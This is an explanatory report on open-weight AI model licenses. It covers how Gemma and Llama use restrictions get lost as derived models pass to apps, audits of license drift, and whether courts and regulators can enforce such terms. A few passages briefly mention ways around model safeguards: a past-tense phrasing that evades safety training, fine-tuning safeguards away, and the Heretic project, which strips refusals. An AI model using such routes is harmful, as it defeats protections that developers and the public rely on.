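Google's definition of a derivative covers modified weights and also any other model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma. The outputs themselves are not derivatives, so a company can publish an article written with Gemma without attaching the terms. Chae and colleagues point out that derivatives are much harder to define for models than for software, because people can build on a model's outputs as well as its files. The written definition resolves much of this ambiguity, but a developer who trains on a dataset that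 someone else generated with Gemma may not know that Gemma was involved.

People who modify Gemma may add their own terms as long as these don't conflict with Google's. If they breach the agreement, Google can terminate it, and they must then delete all their copies. The terms may or may not legally bind a later recipient who never saw them.

### One model on its way into an app

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma 2, an older model, to answer customer emails and publishes the result. A second person compresses it, a third re-uploads the compressed files under a new name, and a fourth builds an app with them. The table shows what each person must do and how the terms can get lost.

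| Step | What Gemma's terms require | How the terms can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Meet all four conditions when publishing the model | The developer leaves the license field blank or selects a familiar license such as Apache 2.0 |
| Compression | Pass on the same terms and mark the files as modified | The person uploads the new weights without the license and notice files |
| Re-upload | Pass on the same terms, even if the files are unchanged | The new page doesn't mention Gemma, so readers can't look up the original terms |
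| Use in an app | Include the restrictions in the app's terms if the app contains or hosts the model | The developer displays only the MIT license for the app's own code |

None of these people needs to intend harm, although some uploaders leave out a gate on purpose. The first developer may rely on software that writes the model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found phrases such as "automatically generated" on the cards of about 30% of derived models. On average, a derived model's card was about half as long as the card of the model it came from.

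Licensing can also confuse developers who check the terms. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a research paper that used several open-weight models, notes that Gemma's code has an Apache 2.0 license but the Gemma 2 weights do not. Someone who reads only the code's license could conclude that the model has no use restrictions.

Compression has become more important as models have grown. In the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues studied, compressed models drew 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024. Some people who repackage models do keep the terms; one repackaged copy of Gemma 2 on Hugging Face includes Google's full agreement as a license file.

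The last developer's obligations depend on how the app gets the model. If the app includes the weights or runs them on the developer's server, the developer is distributing Gemma. But many projects on the code-sharing site GitHub only name a model on Hugging Face in their code, and each user's computer downloads the files from there. The developers of these projects may not be distributing the model. If the named copy has no gate, the program can download it without anyone opening the page that shows its license.

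### How often derived models change license

Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can record which model theirs came from. They compared the license tags, short labels that uploaders choose, on 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The tags differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000.

To find a pattern in the changes, they counted how many models went each way between every two licenses and drew an arrow in the more common direction. For example, if 90 models went from Gemma's license to Apache 2.0 and 10 went the other way, the arrow would point from Gemma to Apache. The 20 most common licenses produced 140 arrows.

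Next, they searched for the ranking of the 20 licenses that best matched the arrows. An arrow from Gemma to Apache matches any ranking that puts Gemma before Apache. The best ranking matched 132 of the 140 arrows and 84% of the individual changes. If people had switched licenses at random, no ranking could have matched much more than half.

Gemma's license came first in the ranking, followed by those of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and two RAILs. Most of the licenses near the end of the ranking allow any use. When models derived from Gemma changed license, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers prefer openness more strongly than they fear being sued.

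The 84% figure is the share of license changes that followed the ranking, which reflects where models tended to move rather than how strict each license is. It therefore doesn't measure how many changes removed restrictions. MIT comes before the licenses for BLOOM and Llama 3.3, so a change from MIT to either of these follows the ranking even though it adds restrictions. Such a change might even be a correction, if the parent model was itself built on Llama and had the wrong license tag.

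Ranking licenses by what they allow would distinguish changes that remove restrictions from changes that add them. *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders* (Oderinwale, Atkinson et al., 2026) uses language models to compare every pair of 93 licenses that Hugging Face users can select. It defines one license as stricter than another if anything that complies with the first also complies with the second, but not the reverse. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, a non-commercial license might allow a hobbyist to build a surveillance tool but not to sell a harmless app, while a RAIL might do the opposite, so switching between them removes one restriction and adds another.

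The 14.98% rate is also a poor guide to restricted models. Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60% of the licenses in the data, and people who build on models with these licenses have little reason to choose a different one. Modified versions of models with use restrictions could therefore change license much more often than average. Some changes are legitimate, such as a developer adding restrictions to a modified version of an Apache model. The data also leaves out pairs where the uploader didn't record the model's parent.

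### How small losses add up

Even if most people pass on the terms, many copies can end up without them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 85% of recipients at each step keep the terms and that nobody restores them once they are gone. After four steps, the share of copies that still have them is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 52%.

If 95% of copies kept the terms at each step, 81% would still have them after four steps. For 90% to still have them after four steps, more than 97% would have to keep them at each step.

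The calculation treats all copies as equally important, but one popular copy can matter more than thousands of obscure ones. If a well-known group compresses a model and omits its license, everyone who builds on that version starts without the terms, however careful they are. The rate also varies by step and seems to be lowest when developers build a model into an app.

### From models to apps

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the first large audit to follow licenses from datasets to models to apps. They collected records of 1.6 million models but limited their search for apps to the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They kept only projects whose Python code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it, for instance in a comment. This left 136,375 GitHub projects that used 6,999 models.

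They ran the scanner ScanCode on each project's license files to identify its licenses. Then they grouped the licenses into categories, such as permissive, non-commercial and use-restricted, and compared the model's category with the project's.

Projects kept the license category of a use-restricted model in only 0.4% of cases and that of a non-commercial model in 6.7%. For copyleft licenses, which require derivatives to have the same license and have long been common in software, the figure was 25.3%. For permissive licenses such as MIT, it was 91.9%, which is unsurprising because most projects on GitHub have a permissive license anyway.

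Jewitt and colleagues also used a set of rules to decide which licenses conflict. They counted conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project, or 35.5%. In nearly all of these, a project with a permissive license used a model with a more restrictive one.

However, most of these conflicts may not be breaches. A project's MIT license normally covers the code that its developers wrote, and the model can keep its own terms. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that licenses with use restrictions commonly require an app to include the model's terms "even if the application's own code is under a different license". *The Truth Was Never Gone*, for example, releases code and results but no weights, and tells users that the Gemma and Llama terms still govern models derived from them.

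The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how the rules treat use-restricted models in permissively licensed projects. These cases account for 84.9% of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues also applied two older sets of rules to the same links. The European Union's rules flagged 3.2%, and those from *PeaTMOSS* (2024), an earlier study of models in open source software, flagged 1.1%. They argue that the older rules miss real conflicts because they weren't written for AI licenses. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that 35.5% is correct.

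The very low retention rates are more reliable. ScanCode can detect several licenses in one project, so it would often have found a copy of the model's license if the developers had included one. Apparently few did, so someone reading a project's license files would rarely learn that the model has use restrictions. This doesn't prove that the developers broke the terms, since many may not have distributed the model.

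A second study by the same team, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an app. Use-restricted licenses survived the step from model to app in 4.2% of cases, ten times the earlier rate but still very low. For example, of the 321 apps that used the code-writing model StarCoder and had a recognizable license, 314 had dropped its license category. The sample leaves out models whose developers don't declare their training data, and most developers don't. The study also again compares license labels rather than the text of the licenses.

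Ordinary software has a similar problem. Oderinwale and colleagues checked 9.3 million packages in five ecosystems and found that 12.3% to 57.4%, depending on the ecosystem, had a more permissive license than something they depended on. Developers of AI apps may therefore be following habits from ordinary software, where mismatched license labels are common and do not always mean that anyone has broken a license.

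Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found at least one license conflict in 52% of the supply chains they examined, though they counted even small differences between permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0. They reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned. By the time the paper came out, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed 8, and 6 of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licenses. The other 49 may also be real, since developers may have ignored the reports or not yet replied.

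Wang and colleagues also found signs that many developers are confused about licenses. Questions about what a license means made up 21.1% of the licensing discussions on model pages, compared with 3.6% of those on software projects. Half of the discussions on model pages were still unresolved after two years.

### Missing license texts

Even an accurate license tag doesn't include the license's terms. The tag "gemma", for example, doesn't list the uses Google forbids, and some tags don't lead to any license text. Oderinwale and colleagues collected 1,479 additional license names from Hugging Face pages and found the text of only 249.

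For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues looked for the license text in material labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. They audited only these three licenses, all of which require people who redistribute the material to include the license text and keep the copyright notice. They use "permissive-washing" to mean labeling something as free to use while leaving out the documents that the license requires.

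The audit covered 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 apps. A license text counted as present if the scanner found at least 90% of it.

| Type of material | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Apps | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, only 7 had both the text and the notice.

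Website design is probably the main reason for the gap between models and apps. GitHub projects conventionally have a license file in their main folder. On Hugging Face, the uploader records the license in the model card's settings, and the page displays a license tag even if the license text is missing.

The team also checked whether copyright notices were kept in reuse, starting with the few datasets and models that had both documents. Of 58 models trained on such datasets, 16 kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 cases where an app used such a model, the app kept the model's notice in 121 (5.75%).

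The finding that texts are missing is solid. The team's search could overlook files in unusual places, but in a check of 364 model repositories, it failed to find any of the licenses present in only 8. The survival figures are weaker, since the first is based on 58 models and a notice had to match word for word, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. An app that only names a model may also have no duty to reproduce the model's notice.

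The audit didn't examine RAILs or the Llama and Gemma licenses, so it can't show how often their texts are omitted. Developers who write their own restrictions have more reason to include the text than those who choose MIT. But the audit does show that people often fail to include even a short, standard text when the license requires it. They are probably not much more careful with a flow-down clause that has four conditions.

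### A better way to measure drift

The audits give good evidence that license labels often change, that restrictions are rarely visible in apps, and that many models on Hugging Face lack license text. They do not show how often people breach a flow-down clause. To measure that, researchers would have to examine individual copies rather than compare categories.

Researchers could measure how often restrictions disappear by taking a random sample of models and apps derived from a restricted model such as Gemma 2. For each one, they would check whether the developer distributes or hosts the weights, since otherwise the clause requiring developers to pass on the restrictions may not apply. They would then look for the restrictions in the license files, the model card and the app's terms of service. Finally, they would weight each model or app by its number of users, so that a popular app counted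 for more than a student's experiment.

This would be slow, because a person would have to read many of the documents, and it would still miss private apps. But it would show how many people who receive a restricted model can find out what they may not do with it, which is more useful to know than whether two labels match.

### Technical remedies

Hugging Face could automatically copy the parent's license tag to each derived model and warn uploaders who try to replace it with a looser one. Jewitt and colleagues similarly recommend in their July 2026 study that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licenses of a project's sources beside its own and warn about conflicts. Either change would catch developers who choose Apache 2.0 for a Gemma derivative out of habit.

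Automatic inheritance works only if a model's parent is listed on the website. The February 2026 audit found that 29.6% of models on Hugging Face list a parent. Some of the others were trained from scratch, but a derivative whose uploader doesn't name its source would inherit no terms. The website could also copy an error in the parent's listed terms to its derivatives. A merged model may have several parents with conflicting terms, and a person would have to decide which terms apply or whether anyone may distribute the model.

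Software can fill in some missing information. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that more than half of the fields for the license and the method of modification were empty. They trained a program to predict missing entries from a model's tags and its configuration file, which describes the model's structure. The predictions let them trace more than twice as many chains of licenses, and the share of incompatible patterns rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

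However, the predicted license may not be the one that applies, because the program learns from the tags that uploaders chose, including the wrong ones. If people often label Gemma derivatives as Apache 2.0, it may learn to do the same. Its predictions would be more useful as suggestions during upload, which a person could check against the original license, than as a substitute for that license.

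Machine-readable terms would make more checks possible. Software companies already use a "bill of materials", a structured list of a product's components and their licenses. *Don't Trust the Label*, by Jewitt and colleagues, says that two existing standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe a whole chain from dataset to app, but that no tool fills in the lists automatically. Scanners are starting to recognize AI licenses. AboutCode's license database for its ScanCode scanner includes Gemma's list of prohibited uses, so the scanner can identify that text, but only if the project still contains it.

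Other tools help developers choose a license. Jewitt and colleagues' program could suggest at least one compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and apps in the 2025 audit. If the model is use-restricted, though, the developer may only need to add the missing terms and could keep the MIT license for the app's code. A company that wants to sell an app built on a non-commercial model can't solve the problem by changing the app's license.

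Wang and colleagues built a program that checks licenses for conflicts. It scored 87% on a measure that accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, compared with 76% for the best earlier tool they tested. The program could help screen thousands of projects, but a developer would still need to check the results before accusing anyone of a breach.

All these tools depend on honest users. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can delete the tag, rename the files and claim to have trained the model from scratch. A machine-readable ban on surveillance can't stop anyone from using the model that way, because the software that runs the model can't detect what the user plans to do with the output. Jewitt and colleagues therefore advise developers who need compliance to add contracts or gated access. Those measures would do little against drift, because it mostly affects people who get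 the model from someone other than the developer.

Better tracking of license restrictions would help most with accidental breaches. A company that sees the restrictions on an earlier Gemma model before it launches an app can change its plans or pick another model. Gemma 4 avoids the problem because its license has no list of forbidden uses to pass on.

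## Whether courts and regulators give the terms force

A developer can enforce its terms only if it has a legal claim against the person who breaks them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argue that developers may have no such claim in the United States.

Their argument begins with ownership. A license is permission to do something that the licensor could otherwise forbid. If a developer owns no rights in a model's weights, people who have the files don't need its permission to copy or run them, so a threat to withdraw that permission has little force.

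### Copyright in model weights

Open source licenses work in the United States because copyright protects software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen had released model-railroad software under a license that let anyone reuse it if they credited the authors and marked their changes. A company used some of the files in its own product without doing so. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that Jacobsen could enforce these terms as conditions of a copyright license. Someone who ignored them was copying without permission, so Jacobsen could sue for infringement as well as breach of contract. Copyright doesn't depend on agreement, so an infringement claim also works against people who never accepted the license.

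Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. US copyright law protects only works with a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said that someone who merely prompts an AI system does not author its output, because the system determines how to carry out the instructions. The same reasoning could apply to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

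Courts protect software in its machine-readable form, even though nobody typed the ones and zeros, so one objection is that they should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley reply that machine-readable software is a translation of a program that a person wrote. Weights differ because they are not translated from anything a person wrote.

Developers could also argue that the weights contain a collection of training data in which they hold copyright, but they own little of that data, and scraping whatever they can from the internet involves little creative selection. A developer could instead train a model to memorize text it owns, then argue that anyone who copies the model copies the text. Few developers would want to make this argument in court, since writers and artists are using a version of it to sue AI companies. The software that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but users can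 run the same weights with other software.

Even if a developer owns the copyright in its weights, it might have only a contract claim against someone who breaks a use restriction. Breaking a license term counts as copyright infringement only if the term is tied to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used a bot broke the game's rules without infringing its copyright. A ban on using a model for medical advice resembles the ban on bots more than it resembles Jacobsen's rule about credit.

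No American court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights, but Meta acts as though it does. It requires anyone who distributes Llama 3.2 to include a copyright notice naming Meta, and it relied on the same assumption when it sent takedown notices over the leaked LLaMA.

### Whom a contract binds

Even without copyright, a developer can sue for breach of contract. American courts require little to find that an online contract exists. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, enforces terms that a user had to click to accept, but usually not terms that are only posted on a website. If a notice beside a button says that anyone who continues accepts the terms, the result depends on the details.

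In most American courts, a user who ticks a box to accept a model's terms before downloading it forms a contract, even without reading them. According to Henderson and Lemley, the official download pages for Meta's Llama models and Stability AI's image models meet this standard. Meta's claim that using a model counts as accepting its policy is much weaker against someone who got the files elsewhere and never saw the policy.

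A contract binds only the people who made it. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in, so Meta's terms for account holders didn't apply to that collection. Someone who downloads a model from a third party's ungated page can similarly argue that the developer's terms don't apply to them.

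Flow-down clauses solve only part of this problem. If a user who accepted Gemma's terms reposts the model without them, Google may have a claim against that user, but it has no contract with the people who download the new copy. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on a physical object or a piece of software against later owners, but Henderson and Lemley expect them to resist doing so where the developer has no underlying property right.

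### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because American contract law is state law and federal law can override it, which lawyers call preemption. The federal Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and most courts apply this bar even to material that isn't copyrighted. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to copy, and a company could undo that choice if state courts let it forbid copying by contract. *Contractual Override* (2025) points out that the Act also limits copyright owners, whose exclusive rights are subject to exceptions such as fair use.

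The courts disagree about how far this goes. Three cases show the range.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc under a license that allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the license, even assuming the listings were not protected by copyright. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, while copyright restricts everyone. Courts that follow this case almost never find that copyright law overrides a contract.

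In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the lyrics website Genius accused Google of breaching the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act overrode the claim, because Genius was using a contract to control copying.

*X v. Bright Data* (2024) arose when Bright Data collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter. Judge William Alsup, in California, found that X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, which is a separate test from whether they create an equivalent right. X's users own their posts, and X was trying to exclude others from material it had no right to keep for itself. He distinguished X's terms, which it imposed on hundreds of millions of people, from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. He later let X pursue an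 amended claim that the scraping had slowed its servers, but someone who runs a model at home puts no load on the developer's computers.

Judge Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, though Henderson and Lemley think it could be decisive for AI terms if other courts adopt it. A license that covers millions of anonymous downloads has much in common with X's terms, but Meta and Google built the weights they license, while X's users wrote the posts.

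### Which clauses are most likely to survive

A court could enforce one clause of a license and not another. The table gives a rough forecast, based on Henderson and Lemley's analysis, for a user who accepted the terms.

| Clause | Court that follows *ProCD* | Court that follows *Genius* | Court that follows *X v. Bright Data* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No using the model's output to build a competitor | May survive, subject to antitrust law | Probably fails | Probably fails |
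| No commercial use | Very likely survives | Fails if it amounts to a ban on copying | At risk |
| No harmful uses | Probably survives | Best chance if specific and unrelated to copying | Uncertain |

Bans on building competitors are the weakest terms. They control what people do with a model's output, which the developer usually doesn't own and often says belongs to the user. They also restrict competition, which gives a court another reason not to enforce them. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to let a software company enforce its copyright because its license barred customers from developing rival software for 99 years. California voids most agreements not to compete. AI companies also defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, so a judge may have little sympathy when they try to stop others from learning from their models. Meta's Llama 2 license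 banned using the model's output to improve competing models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead requires developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's output to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Non-commercial clauses have a better record, since the court in *ProCD* enforced one. Courts also tend to uphold promises to pay, and a developer can argue that a non-commercial clause is a way to charge businesses while giving researchers free access. Henderson and Lemley answer that a developer who wants payment can ask for it directly, and that X's wish to be paid counted against it in *X v. Bright Data*. The payment argument would probably help Black Forest Labs, which sells commercial licenses, more than Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGenome terms exclude companies altogether.

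Responsible-use terms are the furthest from copyright because they usually concern the harm a user does. Cases about people's control over their own image offer a comparison. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), surfers sued a clothing company for printing an old photograph of them in its catalog. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed, partly because the company had gone beyond republishing the picture by naming the surfers and selling shirts like the ones they were wearing. A developer could similarly argue that its ban on impersonation concerns deception rather than the copying of weights.

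This argument doesn't cover every term in an acceptable-use policy. The image company Midjourney once threatened to collect money from users who infringed other people's intellectual property, and a court would probably see that as a copyright claim in another form. The policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to remove the model's safety measures. Because this limits modification of the weights, and copyright law grants control over modified versions, the restriction may be easier to challenge than the policy's ban on impersonation.

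The terms most likely to hold up in court are often specific bans on acts that are already crimes, such as fraud. A contract could add more to existing law by restricting hate speech and political misinformation, much of which the First Amendment prevents US lawmakers from banning. But clauses on these subjects tend to be vague, and Henderson and Lemley warn that enforcing them widely could give a few large companies control over what people may say with AI.

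### Anti-circumvention and anti-hacking laws

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, is unlikely to help developers whose contract claims fail. Weights that anyone may download have no lock, and the Act doesn't help a developer whose weights have no copyright. A developer could argue that safety training is a lock because it stops a model from reciting memorized copyrighted text. But users sometimes get past this training by accident, for instance by putting a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's safeguards is not circumvention, even by fine-tuning.

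The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Many courts used to apply it to anyone who broke a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people with lawful access violate the act only if they enter a part of the system that is off limits to them, not by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

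Some scholars think that stripping out a model's safeguards could count as unauthorized access to the abilities behind them. Henderson and Lemley find this unconvincing, because the developer has already handed over the entire model. The law against unauthorized access would be more useful against someone who broke into the download page, for example by stealing an approved user's access token, but it would not restrict what approved users do with the model after downloading it.

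### Three people who break the same rule

Suppose that three people each use a Llama model to run a chatbot that poses as a real doctor, which Meta's policy forbids.

The first runs a small American company and accepted the license on Meta's page. Meta can sue for breach of contract. It can also end the license, and ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* notes that the user must then delete the model immediately, which could badly disrupt a business that depends on it. A court might order the company to stop. Damages would be harder to get, because Meta gave the model away and the chatbot mainly harms the patients and the doctor. The company could also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. Meta's license sends disputes to California's courts, so Meta could not count on the judge following *ProCD*. But the company may well give in long before a ruling, because it has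 a name, an address and customers.

The second person downloaded a copy from a page with no gate and no mention of Meta's terms, so Meta has no clear contract with them. Meta could seek an injunction and damages for copyright infringement, but it would have to prove that copyright covers the weights and that the ban on impersonation is a condition of the license. It could more easily pursue the uploader, who was required to pass on the license and may have clicked to accept it. That might get the page taken down, but the chatbot would keep running.

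The third person lives abroad and uses a false name. If this user clicked through Meta's gate, Meta's contract claim is in principle as strong as the one against the company, but Meta would have to identify the user and deliver the court papers. If the user ignored them, Meta could win by default, but it would then need a foreign court to enforce the judgment against someone who may have no money. In practice Meta would do better to ask the company that hosts the chatbot to remove it, but there is no such company if the user runs the chatbot privately and sends its replies by hand.

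### Arguments that the terms are stronger

Henderson and Lemley often hedge their claims, and a court could disagree with them on copyright. US copyright law requires only a small amount of creativity. Developers decide which data to include and how the model should respond to thousands of kinds of request, and some write fine-tuning examples themselves. A judge who saw how much work goes into a model's character might find enough human authorship in the result. The judge might also hesitate to let people copy an entire file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, although copyright law doesn't reward expense alone.

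A developer's contract claim could even be stronger if weights fall outside the subject of the Copyright Act. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas fall outside it, so the Act did not override a state-law claim about them. A developer could make the same argument about weights. Henderson and Lemley think the case was wrongly decided and hope that courts ignore it.

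Trade secret law is an option for restricted releases. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not copyright covers it. A developer who gives weights to twenty partners under a strict confidentiality agreement may have a good claim against a partner who leaks them, and against an outsider who knowingly exploits the leak early on. Once the files have spread across the internet, they are no longer secret. A model that anyone can download after ticking a box was probably never secret.

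Some developers may have stronger legal claims outside the United States. The European Union has a separate 15-year right for databases, which protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting their contents, even if no creativity was involved. It probably fits a curated training dataset better than the finished model, because the items in a database must be independent and individually accessible, and a single weight has no meaning on its own. British law recognizes copyright in computer-generated works and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. That person could be an AI developer, though the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have questioned whether weights qualify for copyright in Canada and the EU.

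European contract law may give developers a bigger advantage. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from the airline's website after accepting its terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU database rules did not stop Ryanair from restricting the use of its data by contract, even if the data had neither copyright nor database protection. This is close to the opposite of *Genius v. Google*, so a developer suing a European company that clicked to accept its license might avoid the dispute over preemption. The developer would still need a contract with the defendant, so the ruling doesn't help against someone who downloaded an ungated copy.

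### The missing lawsuits

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms. No suit over an open-weight license seems to have become public by December 2026, although a small case could have gone unnoticed and a private settlement would leave no record.

The lack of suits persists even though people violate the terms. Henderson and Lemley call the sexual images that people make with Stable Diffusion a perfect test case, because the model's license forbids harassment and the harm is obvious. Cost is a poor explanation, since some of these companies are large. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers have more to lose than to gain by suing. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it, so a company that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms would help every website that wants to sue it. If the company lost, the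 ruling could weaken everyone's terms, including those it relies on to protect its hosted models.

Legal letters cost less than lawsuits and set no precedent. Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which removes models' refusals, and got it to delete its Llama derivatives. Meta did not have to show that it had a copyright in them. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, Heretic then set up a mirror of its own software on a German site and began working on ways to keep its other models available if a host dropped them.

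Companies do sue over use restrictions when a suspected breach is easier to trace. The legal publisher Fastcase licensed a database of court decisions to Alexi, a legal-research company, and later accused it of using the data to train and run a competing AI product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* explains that the license barred use "inconsistent with the Purpose" that the parties had set out, and that Alexi denied any breach. Fastcase knew who had its data and could point to a competing public product, but developers of open-weight models rarely have either advantage.

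### San Francisco's suit over deepfake sites

Governments can act against misuse without relying on a model's license. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, sued the owners of 16 websites that turned photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nudes. His office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) called the suit the first of its kind. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months, and a deputy city attorney said several used Stable Diffusion, according to SFist's *SF City Attorney Sues the Websites That Are Cranking Out AI Deepfake* (2024).

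Stability AI could in theory have sued the same people for breaking its license, but the city sued under California's unfair competition law. That law lets public officials seek penalties and court orders against a business that breaks other laws. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* cites state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. The city didn't have to show that anyone had accepted license terms or that copyright covers model weights.

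The first result came in May 2025, when a court approved a settlement with Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites. The company agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that ten sites were by then offline or blocked in California. Some domain registrars had helped take them down.

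Progress since then has been slower. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an update that Chiu gave in February 2026. The city had served court papers on eight defendants, and two had settled. It expected to win by default against at least three others and was still trying to serve one more. Eleven of the original sites were down, at least in California. After 18 months, a public prosecutor with a strong case was still struggling with defendants abroad. A developer suing under a license would face the same difficulty with a weaker claim.

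The suit also reached only people who ran a public business. Chiu told Mantzarlis that victims themselves have almost no legal recourse, partly because it is nearly impossible to tell which website made an image. The city's approach works best where the legislature has clearly outlawed the conduct. Even with such a law, legal experts warned that the case could provoke First Amendment challenges, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

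Chiu has since turned to the companies that distribute these tools. In July 2026 he demanded that Apple remove eight "nudify" apps from its store and that Google remove five, as reported in TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Google suspended all five. Apple removed three and contacted the developers of four others, according to The Indian Express' *AI ‘nudify’ apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US*. California law penalizes those who knowingly help others create such images, and a law passed in 2025 also lets victims sue them.

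Henderson and Lemley prefer that legislatures decide publicly which uses of AI are unacceptable and that courts apply those rules to everyone. A company that writes its own rules can leave them unenforced, or enforce only the ones that protect its business.

### License terms in California, the EU and Washington

Some lawmakers have tried to use license terms for public purposes. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, so that people can identify them as AI-made. A developer that licenses its system must require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add the mark. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.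 A 2025 amendment delayed the act's effective date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

The 96-hour rule suits a model with a few business licensees but fits open weights badly, because a developer rarely learns what an anonymous user has changed, and the deadline doesn't start until it does. Henderson and Lemley call the requirement a best effort that gives people little reason to comply. They may be a little too pessimistic, since the act lets public officials seek a court order against a licensee who keeps using the model after losing the license. Officials could do this without the developer suing, though they would still have to find the licensee. The 2025 amendment also relies less on licenses. From January 2027, it forbids websites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly providing systems that don't add the required marks.

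Under the European Union's AI Act, a model's license affects what its developer must do. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The act exempts models released under an open-source license from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

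In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licenses qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. A license fails if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for some uses. Meta's rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users and Moonshot's revenue threshold therefore appear to disqualify their licenses. A developer may still forbid specific uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate. A short ban on helping to build weapons could therefore be acceptable, but a long list that also protects the developer's reputation might not be.

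These rules affect the developer even if no one can enforce the license against a user. A company that adds a research-only clause to a small model takes on paperwork it would have avoided under Apache 2.0. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the act, and the EU's courts have the final say.

In its 2024 report on open-weight models, the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, discussed having a government agency review and approve a model's license before the developer released the weights. Meta had told the NTIA that its acceptable-use policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. The NTIA did not recommend license review. It advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights and be ready to restrict the weights if the evidence called for it.

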